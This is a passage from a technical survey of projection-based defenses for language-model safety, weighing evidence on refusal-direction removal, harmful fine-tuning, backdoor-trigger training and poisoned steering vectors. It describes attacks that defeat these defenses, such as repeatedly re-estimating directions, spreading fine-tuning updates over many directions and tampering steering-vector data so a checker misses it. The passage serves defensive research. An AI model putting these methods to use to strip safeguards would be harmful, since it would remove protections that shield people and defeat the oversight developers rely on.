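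DeepRefusal's headline reduction in attack success, about 95%, is relative and covers four model families and six kinds of attack, most of which don't remove the refusal direction. The rates in the paper's main results give a reduction of about 91%. The training also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, from 6.89 to 5.94. A version that removed the direction at every layer and position wrongly refused 49.5% of borderline harmless requests, compared with 28.5% for the version that did so half the time.

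Even the starting rates differ widely between papers. For undefended Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues report 53.3%, Xie and colleagues report 92.5%, and Piras and colleagues measured 15% in the experiment described earlier. Yu and colleagues set the component along the refusal direction to its average for harmless prompts instead of to zero, and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. Differences in method like these can change the measured rate as much as the defense does.

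*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tests a third version of the idea, with more modest results. It simulates refusal removal during training, each time at the layer where removal does the most damage. This cut the success of refusal removal from 93% to 49% on models with no other defense. When added to two existing defenses against harmful fine-tuning, it cut success from 80% to 64% for one and from 76% to 55% for the other.

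### Longer and more varied refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this repetition concentrates refusal in a signal that is easy to find and remove. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts, each paired with an extended refusal that gives a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful.

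For each model, the researchers then removed the direction that reduced refusal most without making the text too incoherent. This lowered refusal from 100% to 92.7% on the retrained Llama-2-7B, and from 100% to 20.7% on the original. On two Qwen2.5 models, refusal fell by 9.1 and 3.3 percentage points after the retraining, compared with 78 and 80 points before.

Removal also did more damage to the retrained models. The retrained Llama-2-7B's share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89.1%, while the original model stayed fully coherent. The retrained model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the original. An attacker who removes an extended refusal may therefore end up with a less useful model.

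However, Abu Shairah and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with models trained to give short refusals to the same prompts. Some of the protection could therefore come from the extra refusal training.

They also argue that the new refusals disperse the safety signal over many dimensions, because removing the direction shrank the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by only 8 to 14 units, compared with 29 to 34 in the original models. But the difference between two averages is always a single vector, so its length can't show how many directions carry the signal. Extended refusals may instead spread the signal over time. The model starts with a neutral overview and refuses later, so some of the computation behind the refusal may happen during writing, and a direction estimated from the prompt could miss it.

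Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured the spread directly using the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It equals 1 if all the energy lies along one direction and k if it is spread evenly over k directions. In an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, repetitive refusal openings went together with gradients and refusal features concentrated in a few dimensions. More varied openings could raise the stable rank of the gradients and activation changes, and they made refusal harder to remove with one vector. This is the best evidence that spreading itself offers protection, although it comes from one small model.

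### Hiding the refusal direction

A defender can also leave refusal where it is and corrupt the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When a prompt activates the refusal direction, these neurons add a large signal perpendicular to it. The attacker's difference of means then points mostly towards this decoy. The edit takes about two minutes on one GPU, without further training of the model's original weights.

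On Llama-3-8B, the decoys cut the success rate of standard refusal removal from 85% to 1.8%. They also cut the success rate of an automated tool that searches many weight edits for the most effective one from 88.7% to 18%.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by 1 along the refusal direction, and a decoy adds a difference of 10 along a perpendicular direction. The attacker's estimate is then proportional to (1, 10), which has a cosine of about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of overlap. But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, because projecting out (1, 10) still removes the entire average difference at that layer, including the 1. The defense must therefore also depend on variation in the ratio of the decoy to the refusal signal. This ratio varies between prompts because the decoy grows roughly with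 the square of the refusal signal. It probably also changes during the attack, because projections in earlier layers alter the decoy neurons' inputs.

The decoys were much less effective against an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction. This attacker removed one direction, computed a new one on the altered model, removed both, and repeated the process. In the worst case, the attack succeeded on 65% of requests. The best trained defense in the same comparison did only slightly better, at 58%.

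Using several decoys helps against repeated removal but makes each one weaker. If the total energy is fixed at 100, a single decoy has strength 10, 25 equal decoys have strength 2 each, and 100 equal decoys have strength 1 each, no stronger than the refusal signal in the example. Muhamed and colleagues show that an even split gives the best guarantee against an attacker who removes a given number of directions, but the defender has to guess that number.

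Their attacker knows about the decoys but has no copy of the model from before the edit. Developers of open models have often already published the unedited version. Because the decoys leave the original refusal mechanism in place, a direction computed on the unedited version would probably still work on the edited one.

Brugere and colleagues propose another way to make the estimate of the direction unreliable. INSEP fine-tunes a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference of means, and trains it to keep its original answers and refusals. By the *LEACE* theorem, if the means were equal, no linear predictor could distinguish the two kinds of prompt at that point in the model, so refusal would have to depend on nonlinear structure or on activations elsewhere. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP reduced the harm score after single-direction removal from 0.801 to 0.052, and the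 score for the most successful of five attacks from 0.847 to 0.171. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

Their comparison also shows that a low harm score can be misleading. One defense scored 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Another scored 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17% of the model's responses addressed the question.

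### Did refusal spread or move?

Training a model to refuse without direction a doesn't force it to spread refusal over many directions, because the model could move the whole signal to another direction, b. Projecting out a would then fail, but an attacker who estimated the direction again would succeed.

Xie and colleagues tested both attackers. The table shows attack success after removing either the original model's refusal direction (old) or a direction computed on the retrained model (new). Without a defense, 90.4% of attacks succeeded on Llama-2-7B and 92.5% on Llama-3-8B. The circuit breakers defense trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. The percentages beside DeepRefusal give the chance that training removed the direction at any one layer, and the same chance applies to each token position.

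| Model and training | Old direction | New direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary refusal training | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, circuit breakers | 7.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal (50%) | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal (10%) | 56.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal (30%) | 11.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal (50%) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

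The Llama-2-7B results are consistent with refusal moving to a new direction. Ordinary refusal training and circuit breakers protected well against removing the old direction, but removing a single new one made the model answer most harmful requests. DeepRefusal did better. A test that removed only the old direction would have shown perfect protection, but more than a third of the requests still succeeded when the new direction was removed.

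On Llama-3-8B, the outcome depended on the strength of the training. At the 30% setting, DeepRefusal mostly moved the signal, while at 50%, attacks using either direction failed. A second set of results for the 50% setting gives a 3.3% success rate for the new direction. Xie and colleagues also tried directions derived from concept cones and from a linear classifier, but attacks using these succeeded on at most 1.3% of requests. Spreading would explain this, but so would the signal moving somewhere these methods don't detect. Xie and colleagues didn't test the repeated removal that worked against the defenses in the decoy experiments.

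For circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, by contrast, the old direction worked far better than the new one. The training seems to have corrupted the new estimate while leaving much of the original mechanism in place, as decoys do. An informed attacker should therefore try both directions.

Recomputing the direction during training should prevent relocation, because the simulated attack can follow the signal when it moves. When Xie and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, following Yu and colleagues, refusal removal still succeeded on 75.8% of requests with the new direction and 69.3% with the old one. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Training a model with an irrelevant direction removed does little to prepare it for the real attack. This may help explain why the method did so poorly in Brugere and colleagues' retest, but it doesn't explain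 why Yu and colleagues got much better results on the same Llama model.

There is other evidence that refusal can move. Young cites an experiment in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model shifted refusal to an earlier layer without giving it more dimensions. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can also change the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. For a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on medical data, the team chose to strengthen refusal by adding the original model's direction at the new layer. In that case, the direction remained useful even though the best place to apply it had changed.

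### Removal without an estimated direction

Most of these defenses assume that the attacker estimates a refusal direction. Young tested what happens when the attacker doesn't. He compared five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release, using several direction-based methods and one optimised edit. The optimised edit adjusts the weight matrices directly without computing a refusal direction, and it has a much higher rank. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 held-out harmful prompts each edited model still refused.

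The table shows how much more refusal remained in the newer model than in the older one, in percentage points. A positive number means refusal was harder to remove from the newer model.

| Older and newer release | Direction-based removal (average) | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 |
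| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The results for the OLMo pair come closest to what we would expect if refusal were spread over many directions. Direction-based removal left Olmo-3.1 refusing between 42% and 68% of the prompts, depending on the method, while the optimised edit left it refusing only 10.8%. Young suggests that more varied refusal openings could be the cause, as in Labunets's smaller OLMo model, but he did not measure the rank of refusal in either release. Another possible cause is that OLMo models rescale each layer's output after the edited matrices, which lets part of a removed direction back in. Correcting one method for this rescaling still left a gap of 57 points between the two releases. If refusal was spread over more directions in Olmo-3.1, the spreading was not enough to stop a higher-rank edit.

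Optimised edits are not always stronger than direction-based ones. On Qwen3.8-27B, the best direction-based method left 14.0% of refusals in place, while the optimised edit left 40.4%. The two kinds of edit also differ in rank, objective and search method, so Young warns against using a comparison between them to infer how many dimensions refusal has.

He also ran each search only once on the four larger pairs. When he repeated the searches on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the amount of remaining refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The optimised edit's increase of 14.2 points disappeared. Of the changes in the table, only the OLMo increase under direction-based removal clearly exceeded this variation under both models he used to estimate it.

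Nobody has checked the automatic judge against human labels on edited models like these. The same developer made the judge and the OLMo models, and the OLMo training data include prompts from the judge's dataset. With a second judge, from another developer, the OLMo increase was still 32.3 points. The choice of prompts mattered more for Gemma. Its increase under direction-based removal came entirely from a set of malicious-code requests that Young compiled himself. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model kept less refusal than the older one.

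Young also limited the number of search trials and how far each edit could change the model's ordinary output. Other people's public edits removed many more refusals from some of the same models, leaving 1.4% of refusals on Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% on Olmo-3.1. A model that keeps many refusals under his limits may lose almost all of them to an attacker who searches for longer or accepts larger changes. But a missing refusal doesn't always mean a harmful answer. A separate classifier judged about 75% of the answers that weren't refusals to be harmful.

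### What carries over to attackers who spread harm

In most of these experiments, whoever wanted a behaviour to survive controlled the model's training. Most attackers facing a projection defense have less control.

The closest parallel is someone who publishes a LoRA adapter. They can simulate the expected projection during training, much as Xie and colleagues simulated refusal removal, and check that the harm survives before release. The short training run for DeepRefusal suggests that this need not take much compute. Someone who publishes a steering vector has fewer options, because a single vector can't build new mechanisms into a model and can only use other directions the model already responds to.

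A fine-tuning customer may not need control over the training method if the provider applies a projection throughout training. Gradient descent then searches for ways around the constraint, as it did in the *Safety Anchor* trials, so the provider's own training does for the harmful behavior what refusal-feature training does for refusal. The parallel isn't exact, because Yu and colleagues removed a direction from activations, while most defenses constrain gradients or weight updates. If the provider projects only once, after training, gradient descent isn't optimizing against the projection, and the customer would have to choose data that happens to spread the harm across many directions.

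An attacker who can only send prompts can't spread anything and must rely on routes to harm that the model already has.

Acting last is also an advantage. Someone removing refusal works on a finished model and can keep re-estimating directions until the model complies. A defender who fixes a projection in advance gives that advantage to the attacker. A provider can partly recover it by recomputing the harmful direction on the finished model, or by optimising a correction that doesn't depend on an estimated direction. But the provider needs to know which behaviour to look for. Refusal is easy to test because almost any harmful prompt should trigger it, but a harmful behaviour trained in by a customer may appear only in rare circumstances.

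An attacker also needs less of the effect to survive projection than a developer does. A developer wants the model to refuse nearly every harmful request, so the 36.9% attack success rate against DeepRefusal on Llama-2-7B is a serious failure. An attacker who wants one kind of harmful answer may be satisfied with a method that works a third of the time. But instructions that are useful for causing harm must be long and accurate, while a refusal can be a single sentence. A projection that weakens the model's ability to write such instructions could still protect people even if the model no longer refuses. However, Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that this ability is harder to project out than refusal, even before an attacker tries to spread it further.

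## Does projection stop harmful fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can get around a projection defense even when the customer doesn't know the defense exists, because gradient descent can use any direction the defense doesn't block. Some projections fail against ordinary harmful data, while others withstand it but fail against an attack designed to avoid them.

### Removing the harmful part of the gradient

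Grant and colleagues tested projecting out a harmful direction during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch on 4,681 conversations in which the assistant gives cruel or manipulative answers. At every token and after each of the 28 layers, they removed the gradient's component along the "evil" persona vector. The data was not designed to get around this removal. In other runs, they kept the component but set its sign so that it always pushed the activations away from the trait or always towards it. A language model then graded the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil and, separately, for coherence.

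| Gradient component along the evil vector | Evil | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Forced to oppose the trait | 0.5 | 81.8 |
| Forced to favour the trait | 96.1 | 31.0 |

Removing the gradient's component along the evil vector had almost no effect, while forcing that component to oppose the trait nearly eliminated the evil persona. The same changes along a random direction left the score between 90.2 and 91.8. So the evil vector influences what the model learns, but removing it from the gradient doesn't protect the model.

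One possible reason is that training changes activations only through the weights. To a first approximation, a step of plain gradient descent changes the activation h at token t by

Δh_t ≈ −η Σ_s J_t J_sᵀ g_s

where η is the step size, g_s is the gradient with respect to the activation at token s, and J_t describes how the activation at token t responds to each weight. The matrices J_t J_sᵀ can mix directions. Suppose that the persona vector is (1, 0), that the push left after the projection is (0, 1), and that the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation then moves by (1, 2), which includes a movement of 1 along the persona vector.

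The optimiser can cause a similar leak. Grant and colleagues used AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. For example, a gradient of (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6). But AdamW's first step is about the same size in both coordinates, so it is roughly proportional to (1, −1), which has a component of 0.2 along (0.8, 0.6). A provider who wants an exact constraint on the weights should therefore project the update after the optimiser computes it.

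The model may also have learned the persona through other directions. At layer 20, the average cosine between the training push and the persona vector was 0.012, so nearly all of the push was already perpendicular to the vector. The final scores are consistent with both this explanation and a leak. Evidence that the model's activations still moved along the persona vector despite the projection would point to a leak.

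Forcing the sign works differently because it actively opposes the trait. In ordinary training, pushes towards and away from the vector partly cancel across tokens, but a forced sign makes them all add up, which damages the model if training goes on too long. After three epochs, the activations' average component along the vector had gone from −22.8 to −859.8, and the model's answers were completely incoherent. A defender who opposes the trait this way needs a rule for when to stop, such as SPARD's limit on the safety loss.

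Grant and colleagues also studied preventative steering, which adds the persona vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the model the other way, and the push fades as the model adjusts. In the one-epoch test, preventative steering reduced the evil score to 23.6. When the gradient's component along the vector was also removed, the score rose only to 43.2, which means that much of the protection must have come through other directions. They estimated that at most about 8% of the squared size of the change in the gradients lay along the vector.

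Preventative steering still requires the defender to predict which trait the fine-tuning will produce. In longer training runs, a vector for sycophancy reduced the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4, even at high strength. The evil vector reduced the sycophancy score more, from 94.1 to 59.2. An attacker who knows which vector the provider uses can choose a trait that it suppresses poorly.

### Removing a safety subspace from the weights

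Removing one direction may not be enough to stop harmful fine-tuning. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested projections that removed between 1% and 99% of the available directions. They ranked the directions of the difference between aligned and base weights, which Safe LoRA also uses, by strength. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on maths problems mixed with harmful questions and answers, then projected the strongest directions out of the resulting weight updates. For comparison, they removed either random directions or a random selection of the difference's own directions.

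Removing the strongest directions reduced harmful answers and maths accuracy together, whereas removing directions specific to safety should have reduced harmful answers faster. Compared with random projections, removing the strongest directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and maths accuracy more sharply. The exact size of this effect is unclear because the table captions describe the opposite operation, which keeps the chosen directions and removes the rest.

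A broad loss of ability doesn't explain the fall in harmfulness. Two Qwen models kept nearly the same scores on a general knowledge test and rarely refused harmless requests. The researchers found the same pattern when they projected one layer at a time, and in a model that had received a different kind of safety training.

They also tested the "keep" form of projection on models trained separately on harmful data and on maths. Harmful training raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a 1-to-5 scale. Keeping only the part of the update in the strongest quarter of the alignment directions raised the score to 2.34, or 36% of the full increase. Keeping a random quarter raised it to 1.91, or 10% of the increase, although both quarters contained a similar share of the update's energy. The strongest quarter also kept slightly more of the improvement in maths.

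Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether useful or harmful. This casts doubt on Safe LoRA's assumption that the part of an update inside the alignment subspace is the safe part.

The researchers then looked elsewhere for a safety subspace by comparing the main directions of different updates. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any model or layer, although the two might be expected to share safety-related directions because they affect safety in opposite ways. The harmful update overlapped more with the update from maths training.

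However, a subspace has no sign, so moving forwards or backwards along a direction gives the same overlap. Harmful training could therefore undo alignment by moving backwards along directions that maths training also uses. Grant and colleagues' results show how much the sign can matter. Gradient surgery takes the sign into account by removing a component only when the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient.

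Ponkshe and colleagues also projected only the output side of each weight matrix. GuardSpace projects the input side, using activations from harmful prompts, and its projector provided most of its protection. The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against defenses that use subspaces built from weight differences, but weaker evidence against null-space methods such as GuardSpace.

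They object to the assumption that a model has a subspace that contains safety and little else, and that remains valid during fine-tuning. This assumption is stronger than the claim that a direction can control refusal in a fixed model, which they don't dispute.

### Small updates can still be harmful

A provider could instead limit how far fine-tuning moves the model's weights in any direction. *Safety Anchor* tests this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, even though the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88.

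The weights at a fixed distance from the original model form a sphere, and training can move along it from a safe model to a harmful one. A limit on distance prevents this only if every model on the sphere is safe. Training on 500 harmless sentiment examples without a penalty moved the weights a distance of more than 2. A limit tight enough to stop the harmful training might therefore also interfere with ordinary tasks, although the harmless run may have moved farther than it needed to.

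A second experiment penalised changes in the activations at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the average change stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Both experiments show that the size of a change is a poor measure of how harmful it is, but they don't test a projection defense because neither removed any directions.

### Eight random updates

*Safety Anchor* makes the stronger claim that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space, so a defense that blocks a limited set of them will always leave others. It supports this with eight fine-tuning runs restricted to random subspaces. Each update had rank one and the form ΔW = BAᵀ, with A random and frozen, so training could change only B. All eight runs produced harmful scores above 65, close to the paper's results for unrestricted fine-tuning. The finished updates were nearly orthogonal, with the cosine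 between any two below 0.01 in absolute value.

These cosines are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. For two rank-one updates to the same matrix,

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(B₁, B₂) × cos(A₁, A₂)

Because A₁ and A₂ are random, their cosine is close to zero whatever training does to B, and combining many matrices tends to bring the overall cosine even closer to zero. All eight runs could have learned the same B and still produced these results.

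For example, let B = (1, 0) in both runs, with A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1). The two updates are

ΔW₁ = [1 0; 0 0] and ΔW₂ = [0 1; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. They are perpendicular as matrices because no entry is nonzero in both. But both can change only the first coordinate of the layer's output. A projection that removes (1, 0) from the output deletes both updates completely.

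The real runs may have learned similar Bs. A rank-one update adds (A·x)B to the layer's output for an input x. If a layer's inputs share a large average component, A·x will be similar for most of them, and B will act much like a steering vector. Since a single vector can switch off refusal in many models, all eight runs may have learned to add nearly the same one. Comparing the Bs directly would show whether they did.

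The paper's theoretical argument, that a random A almost surely has a component outside any blocked subspace, has a similar gap. It covers only subspaces of the layer's inputs, but a projection can also act on the outputs. If G is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the weight matrix, and the columns of U span the blocked output directions, the gradient available for training B is

(I − UUᵀ)GA

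This is zero whenever all the output directions in G lie within the span of U, whatever A the attacker chooses. Real gradients probably don't lie entirely within a small subspace, but choosing A at random doesn't guarantee that anything will be left after an output-side projection.

Even on the input side, the experiment provides little evidence about GuardSpace, because GuardSpace's projector cancels the update on the sampled harmful prompts for any A. Random choices of A would help an attacker only on prompts whose activations fall partly outside the sampled subspace.

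Most importantly, none of the eight runs included a projection. A better test would collect the B matrices from several runs, find the output directions they share, and project those out while training with a new random A. If the harmful behaviour came back as quickly as it does without the projection, that would be good evidence that training can produce it in many independent ways.

### When the attacker knows the projection

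*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a projection against attackers who knew about it. The defender has the original and fine-tuned weights but not the training data. For each weight matrix, the defender finds the two strongest singular directions of the update and removes them. This is a rank-two projection on the layer's output. The defender computes the directions from the attacker's update instead of choosing them in advance, so the attacker knows the rule but doesn't start with a fixed list of directions.

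The projection worked well against a basic attack that trained only the attention matrices, for three epochs, on up to 100 harmful examples. Removing the two strongest directions restored the refusal rate to 76–100% on four models. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%, although those directions probably contained much less of the update.

Ordinary changes to the training weakened the defense, even though they weren't designed to defeat the projection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defense recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the basic attack, but only 74% when the attacker also trained the feed-forward matrices and 35% when training lasted eight epochs instead of three.

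Lee and colleagues then tested two adaptive attacks: one that spread the update as evenly as possible over the 16 directions the LoRA rank allowed, and one they call the projected attack. The table compares both with an ordinary five-epoch attack. Each attack used 100 harmful training examples, and a moderation model judged which answers were unsafe.

| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Energy in the two strongest directions | Unsafe answers before removal | Unsafe answers after removal | Refusals after removal |
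|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60–61% | 96–98% | 26–62% | 26–66% |
| Spread | 15% | 96–98% | 94–98% | 0% |
| Projected | 41% | 88–90% | 6–26% | 72–94% |

The spread attack defeated the defense completely. If the update were spread perfectly evenly over 16 directions, removing two would shorten it by only about 6%, so there is little reason to expect much protection. The spread update also produced just as many unsafe answers as the ordinary one, even though it was only about 37% as long.

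The projected attack failed, even though it was also adaptive. A defender who tested only this attack might have concluded that the defense resists informed attackers.

#### A test of Safe LoRA's projection

Lee and colleagues also tested a projection in the style of Safe LoRA. They compared it with shrinking the update by a matching amount, which removes no particular direction. The projection worked better than shrinking against ordinary attacks, but no better against either adaptive attack.

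The result with ordinary attacks suggests that the difference between aligned and base weights contains some useful information about safety, though Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments might seem to show otherwise. But the adaptive attacks eliminated the benefit of using that difference. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a published projection defense works against an attacker who knows about it. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and a reimplementation of the method, so other versions may do better.

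#### Spotting an attack or removing more directions

A provider might detect a spread update by how evenly it is spread across its available directions. Lee and colleagues measured this evenness in 75 harmless fine-tuning updates, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The highest harmless score was 0.55, and the spread attack scored 0.97. The attack still scored at least 0.80 when they changed the strength of the spreading.

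But the detector caught only three of the 14 updates for which the projection failed. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning and had no unusual shape. A provider would have caught the sophisticated attacker but missed customers who ran ordinary harmful fine-tuning for longer. The harmless updates also all came from one instruction dataset, so the detector could wrongly flag customers who train on different harmless data.

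Removing more directions can help, but the customer loses some of the improvement from fine-tuning. In nine tests with mixtures of harmful and harmless data, removing four directions restored refusal to between 98% and 100%. The smallest number that worked depended on the share of harmful data, and the shape of the update didn't indicate what it was. Even with that number, the model kept only 28% of its improvement in how closely its answers matched the reference answers, though it kept 98% of its improvement in the probability it assigned to those answers.

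### Freezing layers moves the damage

Freezing some of a model's layers is also a projection, because it removes every component of the update in those layers and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. It removes many more dimensions than deleting a few directions does, so it is a useful test of whether harmful fine-tuning can still work by changing the remaining layers.

To choose which layers to protect, Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at one layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this restored refusal when done at layer 15 or later. The later layers could therefore still produce refusals if they received normal activations, which suggested protecting the earlier ones.

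The researchers then froze the first 18 of the model's 32 layers and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell to between 0% and 1%. The same approach also failed to preserve refusal on the other five models. On Llama, copying the original activations now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28 onwards, so the damage had moved to later layers. With the first 28 layers frozen, the total update was 55% as large as in the unrestricted attack, but the average change to each matrix that was still trainable was 157% as large.

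*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* describes a similar finding for individual neurons. Freezing the neurons that researchers had identified as critical to safety did not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks.

Freezing did protect against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, the Llama model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, but with 25 the protection had collapsed. In a mixed dataset of 100 examples, the refusal rate was 74% to 92% when 5 examples were harmful and 8% to 14% when 15 were. Freezing could help customers who include harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can choose a higher share.

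Refusal rates also understate how well freezing worked, because some answers gave a legal or ethical warning instead of help without using any of the usual refusal phrases. On average, about 30% of the partly frozen models' answers were safe but contained no recognised refusal, compared with 7% after the unrestricted attack. On OLMo-2-13B, the moderation model judged 89% to 95% of answers unsafe after the unrestricted attack and 23% to 63% after the attack on the partly frozen model.

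A severe enough restriction can stop the attack on some models. When only the last layer of OLMo-2-13B was trainable, the moderation model flagged no answers as unsafe. Llama, Qwen and two other models lost nearly all their refusals even when only the last one or two layers were trainable. The number of trainable dimensions doesn't seem to determine the result by itself, because freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the OLMo models worked less well.

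### Directions that change during training

A direction that is accurate before fine-tuning may become less accurate as the model changes. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning turned directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. With the paper's defense, which reinforces refusal during training, they turned by 20.4 degrees.

These angles correspond to cosines of about 0.58 and 0.94. If a harmful behaviour followed the new direction and the defender kept removing the old one, the earlier formula implies that an informed attacker would need a push about 1.2 times as long in the first case and 2.9 times as long in the second. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts doesn't necessarily control how the model responds to them.

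An old direction can also remain partly useful after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the original models and applied them to the fine-tuned ones. The classifiers still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995. But the scores had shifted, so the original threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. A defense that uses a fixed threshold to decide when to act could therefore fail even if its direction still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

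Writing the old refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B was not enough either, as the model recovered little of its refusal. Copying the full activations worked much better, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed more than this one direction.

Some defenses re-estimate their directions during training, and SafeGrad does so at every step. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, SafeAnchor updates its safety subspace as a model learns one domain after another. It also trains the model on safety examples again when safety declines. Re-estimating helps only if the defender's examples still reveal the harmful behaviour, and a behaviour that is rarely triggered may barely show up in them.

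### Anchoring the output

*Safety Anchor* responds to the problem of alternative routes by constraining the model's final activation, just before the output layer converts it into token probabilities. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs a few harmful prompts through the safe model and records the final activation at the end of each prompt. During fine-tuning, the provider penalises changes to these activations:

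L = L_task + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here, L_task is the usual loss on the customer's data, h_ref(x) is the recorded activation for the anchor prompt x, and λ is the penalty strength (50 by default). The penalty keeps the whole activation near its original value instead of projecting out a direction, but a large enough reduction in the task loss can outweigh it.

In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with 10% harmful data in each. With eight anchor prompts, the harmful score averaged 5.68, compared with 70.70 without a defense. Average performance on the customers' tasks was almost unchanged, at 78.17 with anchoring and 78.07 without. On the sentiment task, a single anchor prompt reduced the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6.

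The result depended heavily on the layer. The same penalty left a harmful score of 76.8 at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 of 32, and 5.8 at the final layer. Even with only two layers left after the penalized one, the model could still learn to give harmful answers. This is better evidence than the eight random updates that training can work around an internal constraint, because here the constraint was actually in place.

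The paper suggests that one anchor can cover many requests because harmful prompts produce similar final activations. The average squared distance of these activations from the anchor was 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts came from the sentiment task, while the harmful ones were mostly direct questions, so some of the gap may reflect prompt format.

The hardest attack in the tests was a backdoor. Half of the harmful training prompts contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers, while the other half had no trigger and were paired with refusals. This taught the undefended model to refuse harmful prompts unless they contained the trigger. On prompts with the trigger, the harmful score was 65.68 without the defense and 4.70 with anchoring. The defense therefore generalised to prompts that the attacker had tried to separate from ordinary harmful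 requests.

However, the paper didn't test an attacker who optimised the training data to get around the anchor. Its attacker trains with the standard loss on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. The anchor constrains the activation from which the model chooses the first token of its answer, but not later ones. Training data in which harmful content appears only after a normal refusal could therefore change the rest of the answer while leaving the anchored activation almost unchanged.

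The defense also assumes that harmful prompts are close to an anchor. An attacker could look for disguised requests whose final activations are far from every anchor, and train on those. Using more varied anchors or anchoring several positions within an answer might help, but each addition would constrain the model further and could interfere more with the customer's task.

The provider also has to control the training. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a null-space defense for released models that protects a small, safety-critical part of the weights and lets users train the rest. Its threat model lets the attacker choose the data, optimiser and training procedure, but excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that they take much more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. An informed attacker with more resources would have good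 reason to try those attacks.

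## Does projection hold against prompts and poisoned steering vectors?

In tests so far, projection has done better against poisoned steering vectors and prompts than against fine-tuning, which gives attackers much more control because they can use gradient descent to change the model's weights. But most of the steering vector and prompt tests used fairly weak attacks.

### Cleaning a poisoned vector

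The most favourable result for projection comes from the poisoned steering vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues. Each vector is built from pairs of example texts, one with a harmless attribute and one without it. The four attributes, tested on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, were answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase, and with bold formatting. For each of the eight combinations of attribute and model, the attack replaced about 120 words across 40 texts, mostly with near-synonyms. A language model told to look for harmful or tampered entries flagged only 1.8% of the altered texts.

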